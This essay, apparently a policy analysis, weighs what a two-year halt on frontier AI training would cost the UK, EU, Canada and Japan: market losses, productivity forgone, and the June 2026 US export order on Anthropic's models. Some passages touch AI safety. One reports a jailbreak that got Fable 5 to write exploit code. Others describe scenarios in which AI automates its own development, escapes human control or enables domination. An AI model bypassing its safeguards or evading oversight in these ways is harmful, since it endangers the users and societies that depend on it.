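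A halt would differ from the fund's scenario because existing AI would go on raising productivity. Paper losses can also reverse quickly. The fund lost 636 billion kroner in the first quarter of 2026 as large American technology shares fell (The Next Web, 2026), but it had gained 9.4 percent by the middle of the year, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Norges Bank CEO Warns Disasters, Crises Could Wipe Out $2.4T SWF*.

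### How much of a crash to blame on the halt

Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues think a correction is likely whether or not today's prices are rational. When a technology is new, investors can limit the risk that it fails by holding other assets. Once the whole economy depends on it, they can't, so they demand a higher return and prices fall even if profits rise. If that is right, some of the loss would happen without a halt and belongs in the baseline.

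Suppose a halt cut the value of the euro area's €880 billion by 40 percent. Households, insurers and pension funds would lose about €350 billion, or 2.2 percent of GDP. If the same fall had an even chance of happening without a halt, the expected loss due to the halt would be half that, or 1.1 percent of GDP. That is several times the follower country's direct loss of 0.3 percent in the earlier worked example, but well below its user loss of 3.6 percent.

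A crash can also reduce output, and this loss could be larger than any in the domestic AI industry. Bloomberg's analysts simulated a 20 percent fall in American shares, a jump in uncertainty, higher borrowing costs for companies and a temporary stop to data-centre investment. In the simulation, world GDP was 1.3 percent lower in the first year, or about $1.6 trillion, as Feng (2026) reports in *What AI risks does the global economy face?*, an article for Yicai. Britain's proportional share would be about £39 billion, compared with less than £1.5 billion a year for the data-centre and DeepMind examples combined. The simulation is only a loose guide to a halt on training, which would let companies keep building data centres for inference but might frighten investors more than a 20 percent fall implies.

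The Bank of England thinks AI companies' demand for finance may be pushing up real interest rates around the world, so a halt could make borrowing cheaper for governments and households. But a country as a whole gains from lower interest payments only where the lender is foreign.

### Who would bear the loss in each economy

The claim that these countries have little to lose is roughly right about production but much weaker about wealth, because their residents' savings depend on American companies.

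The UK would probably lose less than 0.1 percent of GDP a year in production. That loss would fall on a few thousand researchers in London, on construction firms and perhaps on the business services that Bailey mentioned. Workers with pensions in global index funds, few of whom work in AI, would lose more in total. The UK's large financial sector also makes it more exposed to trouble in credit markets than the EU, Canada or Japan.

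The EU's loss in production would be smaller on average but would vary widely between members. The Netherlands could lose nearly 0.3 percent of its GDP a year through ASML alone. France's loss would depend on what investors thought of Mistral under a cap, and most other members have little AI industry to lose. Losses on shares would reach households across the euro area, and would be hardest on people with index funds, unit-linked insurance or pensions whose value depends directly on the market. Those close to retirement would be especially exposed because they have less time to wait for a recovery.

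Canada has the most AI financing relative to GDP of the four, but it amounts to only 0.19 percent, and the loss would fall mainly on the staff and investors of Cohere and other start-ups. Canada is much more exposed through its national pension fund. In March 2025 the Canada Pension Plan's fund held about 47 percent of its C$714 billion in US assets of all kinds, equal to roughly a tenth of Canadian GDP. A fall in their value would affect nearly every worker outside Quebec, which runs its own plan, but slowly, through higher contributions or lower benefits.

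Japan would lose almost nothing in domestic AI investment. Its chip-equipment and materials companies, and the regions where they have factories, would bear most of the loss in production. SoftBank's shareholders would be heavily exposed because the company has put tens of billions of dollars into OpenAI. The public pension fund has more than ¥250 trillion in assets and aims to hold a quarter of them in foreign shares. If those shares fell by 53 percent, as in the Norwegian test, the fund would lose more than ¥33 trillion, or about 5 percent of Japan's GDP. Today's pensioners and workers would share the risk with future taxpayers.

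## How much growth would they give up as users of AI?

Companies that create a new technology usually keep only a small part of its value. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators captured about 2.2 percent of the value of their innovations and nearly all the rest went to customers, mainly through lower prices. If AI follows the same pattern, the profits that Canada and Japan miss by having no frontier developer are small compared with their gains as users, and a halt would delay those gains.

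Using data on productivity and profits in American nonfarm business from 1948 to 2001, Nordhaus estimated that an innovator keeps about 7 percent of the savings at first, and that this share shrinks by about 20 percent a year as rivals copy the product. A machine that saves its users $100 a year would earn its inventor $7 in the first year, about $2.30 in the sixth and less than $1 in the eleventh, while the users go on saving $100. With later years discounted at 9 percent, the inventor receives about 2.2 percent of the total savings.

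Nordhaus's estimate is a weak guide to the share of value that AI companies will keep. It averages over all innovations, including many that rivals could copy easily, but few companies can afford to train a frontier model. It also comes from an economy in which most innovators and customers lived in the same country, while a European firm that uses AI pays part of what it saves to foreign companies in fees. On the other hand, customers can switch between several similar models, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Even if AI companies kept 22 percent of the value, ten times Nordhaus's estimate, users would receive the other 78 percent.

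*AI Meets Trade*, an OECD study by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), assumes that competition among AI companies passes the gains on to users. It leaves the production of AI out of its model, so its results measure only what countries gain by using AI.

### What economists expect for each economy

Most published estimates multiply three numbers: how much more productive AI makes workers on the tasks it can help with, what share of all tasks those make up, and how far adoption will rise. If AI raises productivity by 30 percent on half of a sector's tasks, and the share of firms using it rises by 40 percentage points, the sector gains 6 percent. The method comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who used cautious inputs and estimated a gain of about 0.7 percent for the US over a decade.

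Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, made more optimistic assumptions. They took the 30 percent from three experiments with workers, and modelled adoption over ten years on the spread of electricity (slow), computers and the internet (medium) and mobile phones (rapid). They found that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the UK, the same as in the US, but only 0.2 to 0.8 points in Japan. The sectors where AI helps most, such as finance, software and professional services, make up about 23 percent of the British economy and about 15 percent of Japan's. They also expected 30 to 60 percent of firms in the UK, Canada and Germany to use AI in their core work by 2034, compared with 15 to 50 percent in France, Italy and Japan. They estimated current adoption in the UK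 and Japan because the surveys there were not comparable with those in the other countries.

In its 2026 study, the OECD team added trade, using a 76-country model in which AI also lowers import and export prices. In the central scenario, AI adds 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in real income per head, with the UK and the Netherlands near the top. Faster adoption increases the gains by about half, and slower adoption reduces them by about 40 percent. Cheaper imports account for up to half of the gain in some Central and Eastern European countries, so a halt could slow income growth there even if local firms used little AI.

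IMF economists Misch, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe*, expected a smaller productivity gain of 1.1 percent in total over five years across 31 European countries. Luxembourg would gain 2 percent and Romania less than 0.5 percent, mainly because high wages give firms more reason to automate. The results varied widely with the inputs, and Norway's gain ranged from almost nothing in the most cautious of 44 scenarios to 5.1 percent in the most optimistic. Lane (2026), in *AI and the euro area economy*, reported scenarios by ECB staff in which AI adds about 0.2 points a year with slow adoption and 0.3 to 0.4 points with fast adoption.

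| | Gain, percentage points a year | Horizon | What it measures | AI capabilities assumed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 0.4–1.3 | 10 years | Labour productivity | Language models of 2023, with extra software at the upper end | Filippucci and colleagues |
| Canada | 0.2–0.4 (slow adoption) to 0.8–1.3 (rapid), the ranges for the whole G7 | 10 years | Labour productivity | Same | Filippucci and colleagues |
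| Japan | 0.2–0.8 | 10 years | Labour productivity | Same | Filippucci and colleagues |
| Euro area | 0.2–0.4 | 10 years | Total factor productivity | AI affects 40–50 percent of the economy, rising by ten points in some scenarios | Lane |
| 31 European countries | About 0.2 | 5 years | Total factor productivity | Constant | Misch and colleagues |

Total factor productivity is the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Labour productivity usually rises by more than total factor productivity, because firms also buy more equipment. The British and euro area rows are therefore not directly comparable. These figures also cannot be added to an official growth forecast, because forecasters already assume some technological progress.

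### Gains from models that already exist

The OECD economists based their list of suitable tasks on what language models could do in 2023. Their more generous case adds only software built on those models. Misch and colleagues assumed that AI's abilities would stay constant for five years. Developers have since released much more capable models, including agents that do long tasks on their own, so the estimates probably understate what AI can already do.

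These estimates are useful for assessing a halt because they are old, so they describe gains that firms could still get from existing models. Even the UK's 1.3 percentage points a year includes no benefit from models trained after 2023.

Much of the gain from existing models has yet to reach the economy. In the ECB's 2026 survey, the median worker who used AI reported saving three hours a week (Cyprus Mail, *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study*, 2026). Averaged over all workers, including those who do not use AI or save no time, that is about 3.8 percent of working hours in the euro area. The ECB expects AI to raise productivity by about 0.35 percentage points a year, so productivity would take almost eleven years to rise by as much as the time workers say they already save. People may overstate what they save, and the ECB researchers note that the saved hours raise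 output only if workers use them to produce more. But if the reports are even half right, the euro area could grow for several years by making better use of the AI it has.

During a halt, firms could also improve the tools they build around existing models without training new ones. In the OECD's G7 study, AI can help with about half of the tasks in sectors such as finance and software, and the share rises to about 80 percent with additional software built on the same models.

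The ECB scenarios give a rough idea of how much new capabilities might add to growth. Some hold the share of the economy that AI can affect constant, and others raise it by ten percentage points over a decade, as might happen if models improved. With fast adoption, all the results fall between 0.3 and 0.4 percentage points a year, so the larger share adds at most about 0.1 points. The ECB staff were not studying a halt, however, and ten points in a decade is a cautious assumption given how quickly models have improved since 2023.

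### How many firms and workers use AI

The share of euro area workers who use AI in their jobs rose from 26 percent in 2024 to 52 percent in 2026, according to the same ECB survey. Systematic use by firms is less common. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20 percent of firms with at least ten employees used some form of AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent a year earlier. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics found that 23 percent of businesses used it in late September 2025. Statistics Canada found that 12.2 percent of businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the second quarter of 2025, twice the share a year earlier.

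These surveys ask different questions, so small differences between countries mean little. The way firms use AI varies much more. In an ECB study of some 6,000 euro area firms, about 70 percent reported using AI but only 7 percent described their use as significant, according to Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026). Filippucci, Gal and colleagues use the strictest measure and estimate that only about 4 percent of firms across the OECD used AI intensively in their core work in 2024. In EU manufacturing, the share using any AI rose from 7 percent in 2021 to 11 percent in 2024, according to the OECD's *KI Forum* slides.

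ING's *AI monthly* (2026) reports that almost two-thirds of internet users in the euro area said in a 2025 survey that they had not used generative AI, most often because they saw no need for it. Japan appears to be further behind. In a survey summarised by Recruiting Headlines' *A Tale of Two Workforces*, only 18 percent of Japanese workers had used AI at work, compared with 70 percent in Ireland. Age may be part of the reason. In OECD countries, 14 percent of people aged 55 to 75 used generative AI in 2025, compared with 37 percent of all individuals, according to figures collected by ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank.

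The evidence on what firms have gained so far is mixed. *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, a study of more than 12,000 European firms, found that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4 percent on average, mostly in medium and large firms. The ECB study of 6,000 firms found no significant overall difference in productivity between users and non-users. In a survey described by NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), about 90 percent of firms reported that AI had no effect on their employment over the previous three years.

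All this suggests an adoption lag of several years. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and more than three years later Lane still found no clear effect on economy-wide productivity. Firms often spend money on training and reorganisation before a new technology pays off, which can lower measured productivity at first. Economists call this the J-curve.

The lag may be much shorter for the next model, though. A bank that has already rebuilt its customer service around AI can switch to a better model in days. Lane also notes that new technologies have spread faster in recent decades. A small firm that has never used AI might take five years to benefit from a model released today, while the bank might take less than one.

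### A range for the gains that need new models

The tables below use the formula, two-year halt and ten-year count from the earlier worked example, and assume that frontier progress does not make up the lost time afterwards.

The earlier example assumed that each year of frontier progress adds 0.3 percent of GDP. Three other values, all net of what firms pay for the new models, cover a wide range of views:

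- *0.1 percent of GDP.* This is the most that rising capabilities add in the ECB's fast-adoption scenarios.
- *0.4 percent.* Suppose existing models raise productivity by 30 percent on 35 percent of tasks, and adoption rises by 40 percentage points over ten years. The gain is 4.2 percent. If new models raise productivity by 40 percent on half of all tasks, the gain is 8 percent. The difference is 3.8 percent, or about 0.4 percent for each year of progress. Existing models then supply slightly more than half of the total gain.
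- *1.0 percent.* Misch, Park and colleagues (2025), in *How Europe Can Capture the AI Growth Dividend*, report that AI could raise American productivity growth by about this much if it also speeds up the creation of commercial knowledge. They expect a smaller gain in Europe.

| Total loss over ten years, percent of one year's GDP | Adoption lag of 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent for each year of progress | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
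| 0.4 percent | 6.4 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.0 percent | 16.0 | 12.0 | 8.0 |

The middle figure of 4.8 percent is nearly 0.5 percent of GDP a year, several times the production loss of less than 0.1 percent a year estimated for the UK. At the bottom of the range, the two losses are about equally small. These countries therefore have little to lose only if new models add little or spread very slowly.

The next table gives one plausible case for each economy. The UK and Canada get the middle values, because the OECD economists expect similar adoption in both. Japan's gain is half the UK's, which matches the lower end of the OECD estimates, and its lag is longer because few of its workers use AI. The EU's values fall between Japan's and the UK's.

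| | Assumed gain for each year of progress | Assumed lag | Loss over ten years, percent of one year's GDP | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 0.4% | 3 years | 4.8 | $190 billion |
| Canada | 0.4% | 3 years | 4.8 | $110 billion |
| EU | 0.3% | 4 years | 3.0 | $630 billion |
| Japan | 0.2% | 5 years | 1.6 | $70 billion |

Because of the lag, the UK and Canada lose nothing for the first three years in these examples, and Japan loses nothing for the first five. A government that signed the agreement might leave office before the delay affected its economy.

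A worldwide halt would also leave the relative position of exporters largely unchanged, which matters to Britain because it exports so many services. In the OECD trade model, a typical country that adopts no AI while every other country does gains only about 0.03 points of income growth a year. It gets cheaper imports, but its companies lose sales to more productive foreign rivals. The UK is among the countries that lose most in this way. Under a halt, British banks and law firms would go without better models, but so would their competitors in New York. The UK would be worse off if it lost access to foreign models while others kept it, which is a risk it faces without a halt.

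### The case for adopting first

Luis Garicano, a Spanish economist and former member of the European Parliament, thinks Europe should concentrate on using AI. In *The smart second mover*, he and Saa-Requejo argue that Europe has already lost the race to build frontier models, because it has no comparable technology industry, pays two to three times as much for energy as the US, and makes it very hard to build. They also doubt that model builders will earn most of the money, because several companies sell similar models at rapidly falling prices. The profits may instead go to the firms that use AI best. They compare Europe with the US and Germany in the 19th century, which did not start the Industrial Revolution but had large markets in which to apply British technology.

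They propose five measures. The EU would remove rules that slow adoption, including parts of the AI Act that cover manufacturing and health care. It would require AI companies to use open standards so that customers could switch suppliers. It would also pool industrial and medical data for European firms, offer tax breaks for installing AI, and run experiments on how schools should teach with AI.

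Garicano and Saa-Requejo worry that foreign AI companies could end up with the value anyway, as booking platforms do when they charge hotels up to 30 percent. They respond that Spotify and SAP built large businesses on technology that others controlled. A reader of their essay disputed the hotel example, arguing that booking platforms had brought small hotels more customers and helped make accommodation one of the few European sectors where existing firms became more productive. In *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) call the strategy economically rational but object that it leaves Europe with no fallback if it loses access to foreign models.

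A halt would not prevent any of the five measures. It might speed up adoption a little, since companies would have less reason to wait for next year's model. The EU could also recover some of the lost growth by changing its own rules. Misch and colleagues calculated that professional licensing, privacy law and the AI Act together would cut Europe's gains by more than 30 percent if they halved AI's usefulness in the work they cover. That loss would be about 0.35 percent of output after five years, while the halt in the example above eventually lowers EU output by 0.6 percent. But the halving is an assumption, and some of those rules protect patients and customers.

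In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give a broader reason to expect a small early loss. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that its effects will come only as fast as people and organisations change. History gives this some support. Between 1995 and 2005, computers and the internet added 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth. They added much less in Europe, where firms could buy the same computers but services such as retail were slow to adopt them. In the euro area, 7 percent of firms use AI significantly, which suggests that something similar may be happening again.

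The argument is strongest for the first few years, and weaker for a country that follows Garicano's advice and succeeds. In the middle row of the first table, cutting the adoption lag from five years to one doubles the loss from a halt, from 3.2 to 6.4 percent of GDP, because the halt prevents models that the country would have started using sooner. Fast adoption is still worthwhile because the country gains more from existing models.

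### What the estimates leave out

Ageing makes lost productivity growth more serious for a government, especially in Japan. If the workforce shrinks by 0.6 percent a year and output per worker grows by 0.6 percent without AI, total output stays flat, and any growth to help pay for pensions and health care has to come from AI. Existing models could provide some of it, but they help least with physical work such as care and construction. In the OECD's G7 study, AI can help with only 10 to 30 percent of the tasks in the most physical sectors. Japan has large manufacturing and care sectors, so more of its potential gain may depend on models that control robots, many of which nobody has trained yet. The 1.6 percent in the table could therefore be too low for Japan, although a cap aimed at the largest language models might not restrict robotics much.

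The medical loss is hard to count because GDP does not measure longer lives. Misch and colleagues cite evidence that AI already speeds up drug development. Clinical trials take years, so patients might not notice a halt until well after the ten years the tables cover. As an invented example, suppose new models would eventually lead to treatments that save 10,000 British lives a year, and a halt delays them by two years. At £2 million a life, the loss would be £40 billion, or about 1.3 percent of the UK's annual GDP. Some of this research would continue because a cap would not restrict systems such as AlphaFold.

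A halt could help or hurt cyber defence. *AI Preparedness*, a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, recommends AI-powered defence for critical infrastructure because human security teams cannot keep up with automated attacks. A halt would deny better models to hospitals and power companies, but also to criminals who rent commercial AI. Defenders would have time to search their software for the weaknesses that existing models can find. They would lose that advantage if a government outside the agreement kept training models and used them to attack.

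The largest disagreement is about how much AI would add to growth. In the most optimistic forecasts that Lane describes, AI does most mental work and AI-powered robots do most physical work. Some economists reply that tasks that are hard to automate would hold back the rest of the economy. If each year of frontier progress added 5 percent to output, then by the same formula a two-year halt would cost a country with a three-year lag 60 percent of a year's GDP over ten years. No estimate of profits or investment in these four economies comes near that. But in the CFG report's fast-growth scenario, AI systems automate their own development and people struggle to oversee them. Anyone who counts gains of that size as a cost of a halt should also count the larger risk that a halt would reduce.

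## What do these countries face if there is no halt?

For nineteen days in June 2026, a bank in Frankfurt or a hospital in Leeds could not buy the best American models as soon as developers released them. The growth estimates assume that buyers like these would have immediate access if there were no halt.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on 9 June. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to some members of Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for organisations that defend software and infrastructure. Three days later the US Commerce Department sent the company an export control directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says the company had to suspend access to the new model for every foreign national, inside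 or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Allies got no exemption. Anthropic's older models stayed on sale. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, reports that by several accounts this was the first export control on specific AI models instead of chips.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, Americans included.

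Officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several of the weaker models it tested, including the freely available Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. If that is right, the order gave the US little extra protection, though the evidence comes from the company that wanted it lifted.

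Within two days, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" and called the episode another reason for Europe to strengthen its technological sovereignty, according to Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision*. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed nobody, but attributed the problem to over-reliance on certain models and said it would be a mistake to carry on without diversifying, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). French and Dutch politicians as far apart politically as Gabriel Attal, Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders called for AI sovereignty, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026).

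The British government spent the weekend asking the White House for an exemption. *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*, published by The Next Web, reports that a source close to Donald Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. Japan had already made its own deal. On 2 June Japan's Financial Services Agency (2026) published finance minister Satsuki Katayama's announcement that, after talks with the US Treasury, the government and some Japanese financial institutions would get an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Two weeks later Katayama said that Washington had not yet given Japan a precise official explanation of the order, and that if the US was going to decide who learned what, Japan would settle for treatment on a most-favoured basis (Financial Services Agency, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance*, 2026).

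At the G7 summit in Evian, France, that week, delegates and the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, discussed a scheme to exempt a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Newsday (2026) reported that Emmanuel Macron called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction, warned that American AI firms could lose value if they switched off access at will, and promised more money for French AI. Chatham House's *Macron's Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) concludes that the leaders did not address public guardrails on AI, or many countries' wish to control how they use American and Chinese digital products.

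Americans regained access first. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that all of them were American. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the US government (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). It also promised American officials early access to its most advanced new models for testing. None of these commitments gives allied governments any warning of the next order.

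The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited longer. Anthropic offered it Mythos in early June, but on 1 July the European Commission said the offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). Techzine reports that ENISA eventually got Mythos 5, for defensive use only, after months of wrangling over the terms. Some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept the preview version throughout, according to Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (2026).

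The direct damage was probably small. Fable 5 had been public for three days, too short a time for many firms to depend on it, and they could go back to older models. Frequent blocks would matter more. Key (2026) argues in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* that they would leave British companies that build on American models a step behind their rivals. The order also did not slow anyone's research, so for importing countries it had the same drawback as a ban on releasing new models.

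The quick reversal may also be misleading. Several outlets attributed it to industry criticism and worry about foreign rivals, though The Next Web treats this as analysis, not an official explanation. Americans had lost access to the models too, and more than 80 cybersecurity leaders, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, had signed a letter against the order. If Anthropic could have sorted its users by nationality, American customers would have kept their access and had much less reason to complain.

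The US administration has since continued to intervene in model releases. At its request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to approved partners. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that by October the administration had an unpublished framework that works in practice as a licensing system for models. One open question is whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

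### If access holds

In the most favorable forecast, what happened in June was a one-off. American companies want foreign customers and several sell similar models, so competition passes most of the gains to users, as the OECD economists assumed.

Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, describes how access to AI might be enough to keep a middle power prosperous indefinitely. AI creates value only in combination with other things, such as factories, physical labour, expert know-how, relationships with suppliers and trusted brands. Most of those are outside the US, so if their owners keep most of the surplus, most of it will go to people outside the US. Forethought presents this as a hope, and it gets weaker as AI improves, because the owner of a model that can replace experts no longer has to share the surplus with them. Factories and physical labour would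 hold their value for longer. Germany and Japan have more of these relative to their size than Britain, which sells a lot of expertise.

Under this forecast, the earlier estimates of user losses still hold, and only a lower risk of catastrophe or good use of the time a halt provides could make up for those losses.

### If access is rationed

Leicht has argued that middle powers' access to frontier models is under threat, and Forethought agrees with him that the handling of Mythos is evidence of this. These countries become politically weaker gradually, as firms rebuild their work around a model and replacing it gets more expensive each year. A government that can interrupt the supply can then demand a trade concession or a vote in return for continued access, and can get it without carrying out the threat. Leicht advises middle powers to concentrate on deployment at home.

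*Europe 2031*, which predates the June order, follows the same process from the viewpoint of a fictional European Commission official. In its default path, France and Germany respond to American dominance with slogans, modest subsidies and a plan to run critical public services on European software by 2035. From 2026 the best American cyber-defence models reach Europe three to six months late. In 2027 the US and China restrict the release of open-weight frontier models, which removes Europe's fallback. In 2028 the US forces the Netherlands to stop ASML's remaining sales to China by threatening to apply American law to ASML's machines.

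Outright rationing begins in April 2029, when compute is so scarce that the US limits what its companies may sell abroad. A group of about thirty countries, including most of Europe, may together buy no more than 15 percent of any provider's frontier inference. European customers had been using nearly a quarter, so their allocations roughly halve. The Commission proposes retaliation under the Anti-Coercion Instrument, the EU's legal power to answer economic pressure, which could include blocking ASML exports. The proposal doesn't get enough votes because the Netherlands and Ireland fear for business, Poland and the Baltic states fear Russia, and Italy abstains.

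The other three economies, Britain, Canada and Japan, are all in the top tier, which has unrestricted commercial access. Britain and Canada are there as members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The June order did not distinguish between countries by tier.

The main objection to *Europe 2031* is that it depends on many assumptions. Rationing on that scale would require Europe to choose a weak plan, its developers to fall further behind, both superpowers to close off open-weight models, compute to stay scarce, Washington to turn on its allies, and the EU to fail to respond. If each had an independent 75 percent chance, the chance of all six would be about 18 percent. But the assumptions are not independent. A Europe with a weak plan is also more likely to split over retaliation, so the true figure could be higher. Rationing could also happen in other ways, as it briefly did in June without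 a compute shortage.

The link about compute looks the least secure to me as a forecast of American behaviour.

In the scenario, American companies accept the loss of European business quietly because they can resell the capacity at once. If they had spare capacity, they would have lobbied against the rule. The growth gap also opens before the rationing begins. In August 2028 the American economy is growing at 3.8 percent and Europe's at 1.6 percent, although Europe has mostly the same models. The gap comes from American ownership of the AI companies and from Europe's slower adoption and reorganisation. Europe could do something about its adoption and reorganisation by itself.

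Rationing reduces what a country would lose from a halt, because the country would gain less from new models even without one. On the earlier assumptions, new models bring the EU gains worth 5.4 percent of a year's GDP over ten years without a halt and 2.4 percent with a two-year halt, a loss of 3.0 percent. If rationing halved the gains in both cases, the loss would also halve, to 1.5 percent. If the halt also ended the rationing, the EU would gain the full 2.4 percent, compared with a rationed 2.7 percent without a halt, and lose only 0.3 percent.

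| User loss from a two-year halt, percent of one year's GDP | UK | Canada | EU | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access holds | 4.8 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Rationing halves the gains, with or without a halt | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Rationing halves the gains, and a halt would end it | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

A minus sign means the country gains. The EU and Japan would also gain from a halt if, without one, rationing would also have kept their firms from fully using existing models. For the EU to gain, a loss from such rationing of 0.1 percent of GDP a year for five years would be enough.

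A halt probably would not end rationing. Stopping large training runs would free chips and remove the shortage that drives the rule in *Europe 2031*, but it would not remove the security motive. The June order covered models that Anthropic had already trained, so a cap on training would not have affected the order. Those models would also stay the best in the world for longer during a halt, and Washington might guard them more closely. The middle row is therefore a safer guide than the bottom one, unless the agreement that set up the halt also guaranteed access.

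### If one country wins, or nobody keeps control

The third forecast assumes that AI does most of the work of improving AI. The leader's advantage then grows quickly and may become military. In a 2025 paper on the geopolitics of AI development, Amadori and colleagues expect an unchecked race to end in one of three ways: one superpower dominates the world, a rival attacks first because it expects to lose, or people lose control of the AI. They use the term "Vassal's Wager" for a middle power's decision to side with one superpower and hope for the best.

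For the wager to succeed, the patron has to win, the race must not cause a great war, the patron's AI has to stay under control, and the patron then has to respect the sovereignty of an ally it no longer needs. With illustrative chances of 70, 90, 90 and 80 percent, the wager would succeed about 45 percent of the time. The middle power can affect very few of these chances. Britain has slightly more influence than the others because its AI Security Institute helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before release and DeepMind's laboratory is in London. Japan or Italy would depend almost entirely on safety decisions made in California or Beijing.

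Loss of control would harm allies and bystanders as much as the country that built the system, so access to frontier models offers no protection from it. At the American value of a life used earlier, a halt would be worth the UK's user loss of 4.8 percent if it lowered each resident's risk of death by about 1 in 2,100. For Japan, which loses less, a reduction of about 1 in 6,300 would be enough.

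Domination is harder to value in money, because Forethought may be right that people in a dominated country could still be very rich. Suppose British residents would give up a fifth of their income for ten years to avoid it. That adds up to 200 percent of a year's GDP, so a halt that cut the probability of domination by 2.4 percentage points would make up for its cost of 4.8 percent of a year's GDP.

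These thresholds are low enough to make a halt a net gain for anyone who takes the third forecast seriously. Someone who expects slow and uneven change, as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan do, may think a halt would reduce risk by less than the thresholds require. A two-year halt may also only postpone the race. It lowers the risk if researchers or governments use the time to make what follows safer, and a middle power has limited influence over that as well.

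### Securing access instead of seeking limits

Many people who fear the second and third forecasts do not want limits. According to The Decoder, European researchers agreed that the June order was a wake-up call but disagreed about how to respond. Some wanted massive joint investment in European AI, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. Forethought's plan develops the latter view in detail and advises middle powers against building their own frontier models.

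The plan rests on the claim that the US needs its allies to beat China. In its first stage, middle powers keep as much economic and military leverage as they can while AI speeds up its own development. They insist on the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. To get both, they host secure data centres for frontier developers in return for guaranteed access, and adopt AI so widely that cutting them off becomes expensive. They buy large stakes in the developers once they go public. They also support American foreign policy, and build up factories, robots and chipmaking, which become more valuable as AI improves.

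Forethought argues that middle powers should back this up with a threat they are willing to carry out. If Washington refuses access, they would turn to China and sell it the chips and chipmaking equipment that the US now gets. Forethought concedes that this is far outside what politicians would now consider. Later, as AI approaches superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), allies would ask for kill switches on American data centres so that the US could not take their chips and then withdraw access.

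The second stage is a backup plan if the US is heading for total dominance anyway. Middle powers would first demand a pause or a slowdown. Forethought expects that the US might refuse, since it would give up a lot by pausing if the danger of losing control is low. Forethought also regards a pause as a stopgap, because it thinks somebody will eventually build superintelligence. So these allies would also demand that the system be designed to refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty, which would not limit how rich the US could become.

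Forethought itself raises the hardest objection to this. The promise binds only if Americans cannot retrain the AI, turn it off, or train a stronger one without the restriction, which amounts to permanently handing military and political power to a machine. Allies would also find it very hard to check that the promise was true. Forethought therefore suggests that they start early with smaller requests, such as publication of the rules that govern AI models used in the US government, because allies lose leverage as the US pulls ahead. The same reasoning applies to a pause, so a country that wants one has a better chance of getting it now than in an emergency, which is when Forethought would have allies demand it.

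The June order is a test of the first stage. Hosting would not have helped, because the order applied by nationality, not by the computer's location. A French engineer would have lost access to Fable 5 even if it had been running in Marseille. A host government could threaten to seize the data center, but seizing it would yield chips without the model, and the supplier would stop sending replacements. The seized chips could still run open-weight models, which would be of some use in an emergency.

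Hosting may also give these countries little bargaining power. France's advisory council on AI, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, observes that American firms already want a broad presence in Europe and are promoting rapid adoption and cloud systems built with European partners. A government that offers them what they would seek anyway cannot expect much in return. Forethought counters that foreign sites strengthen the developers against their own government. That could matter, since the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, but the developers would still have to obey an export order.

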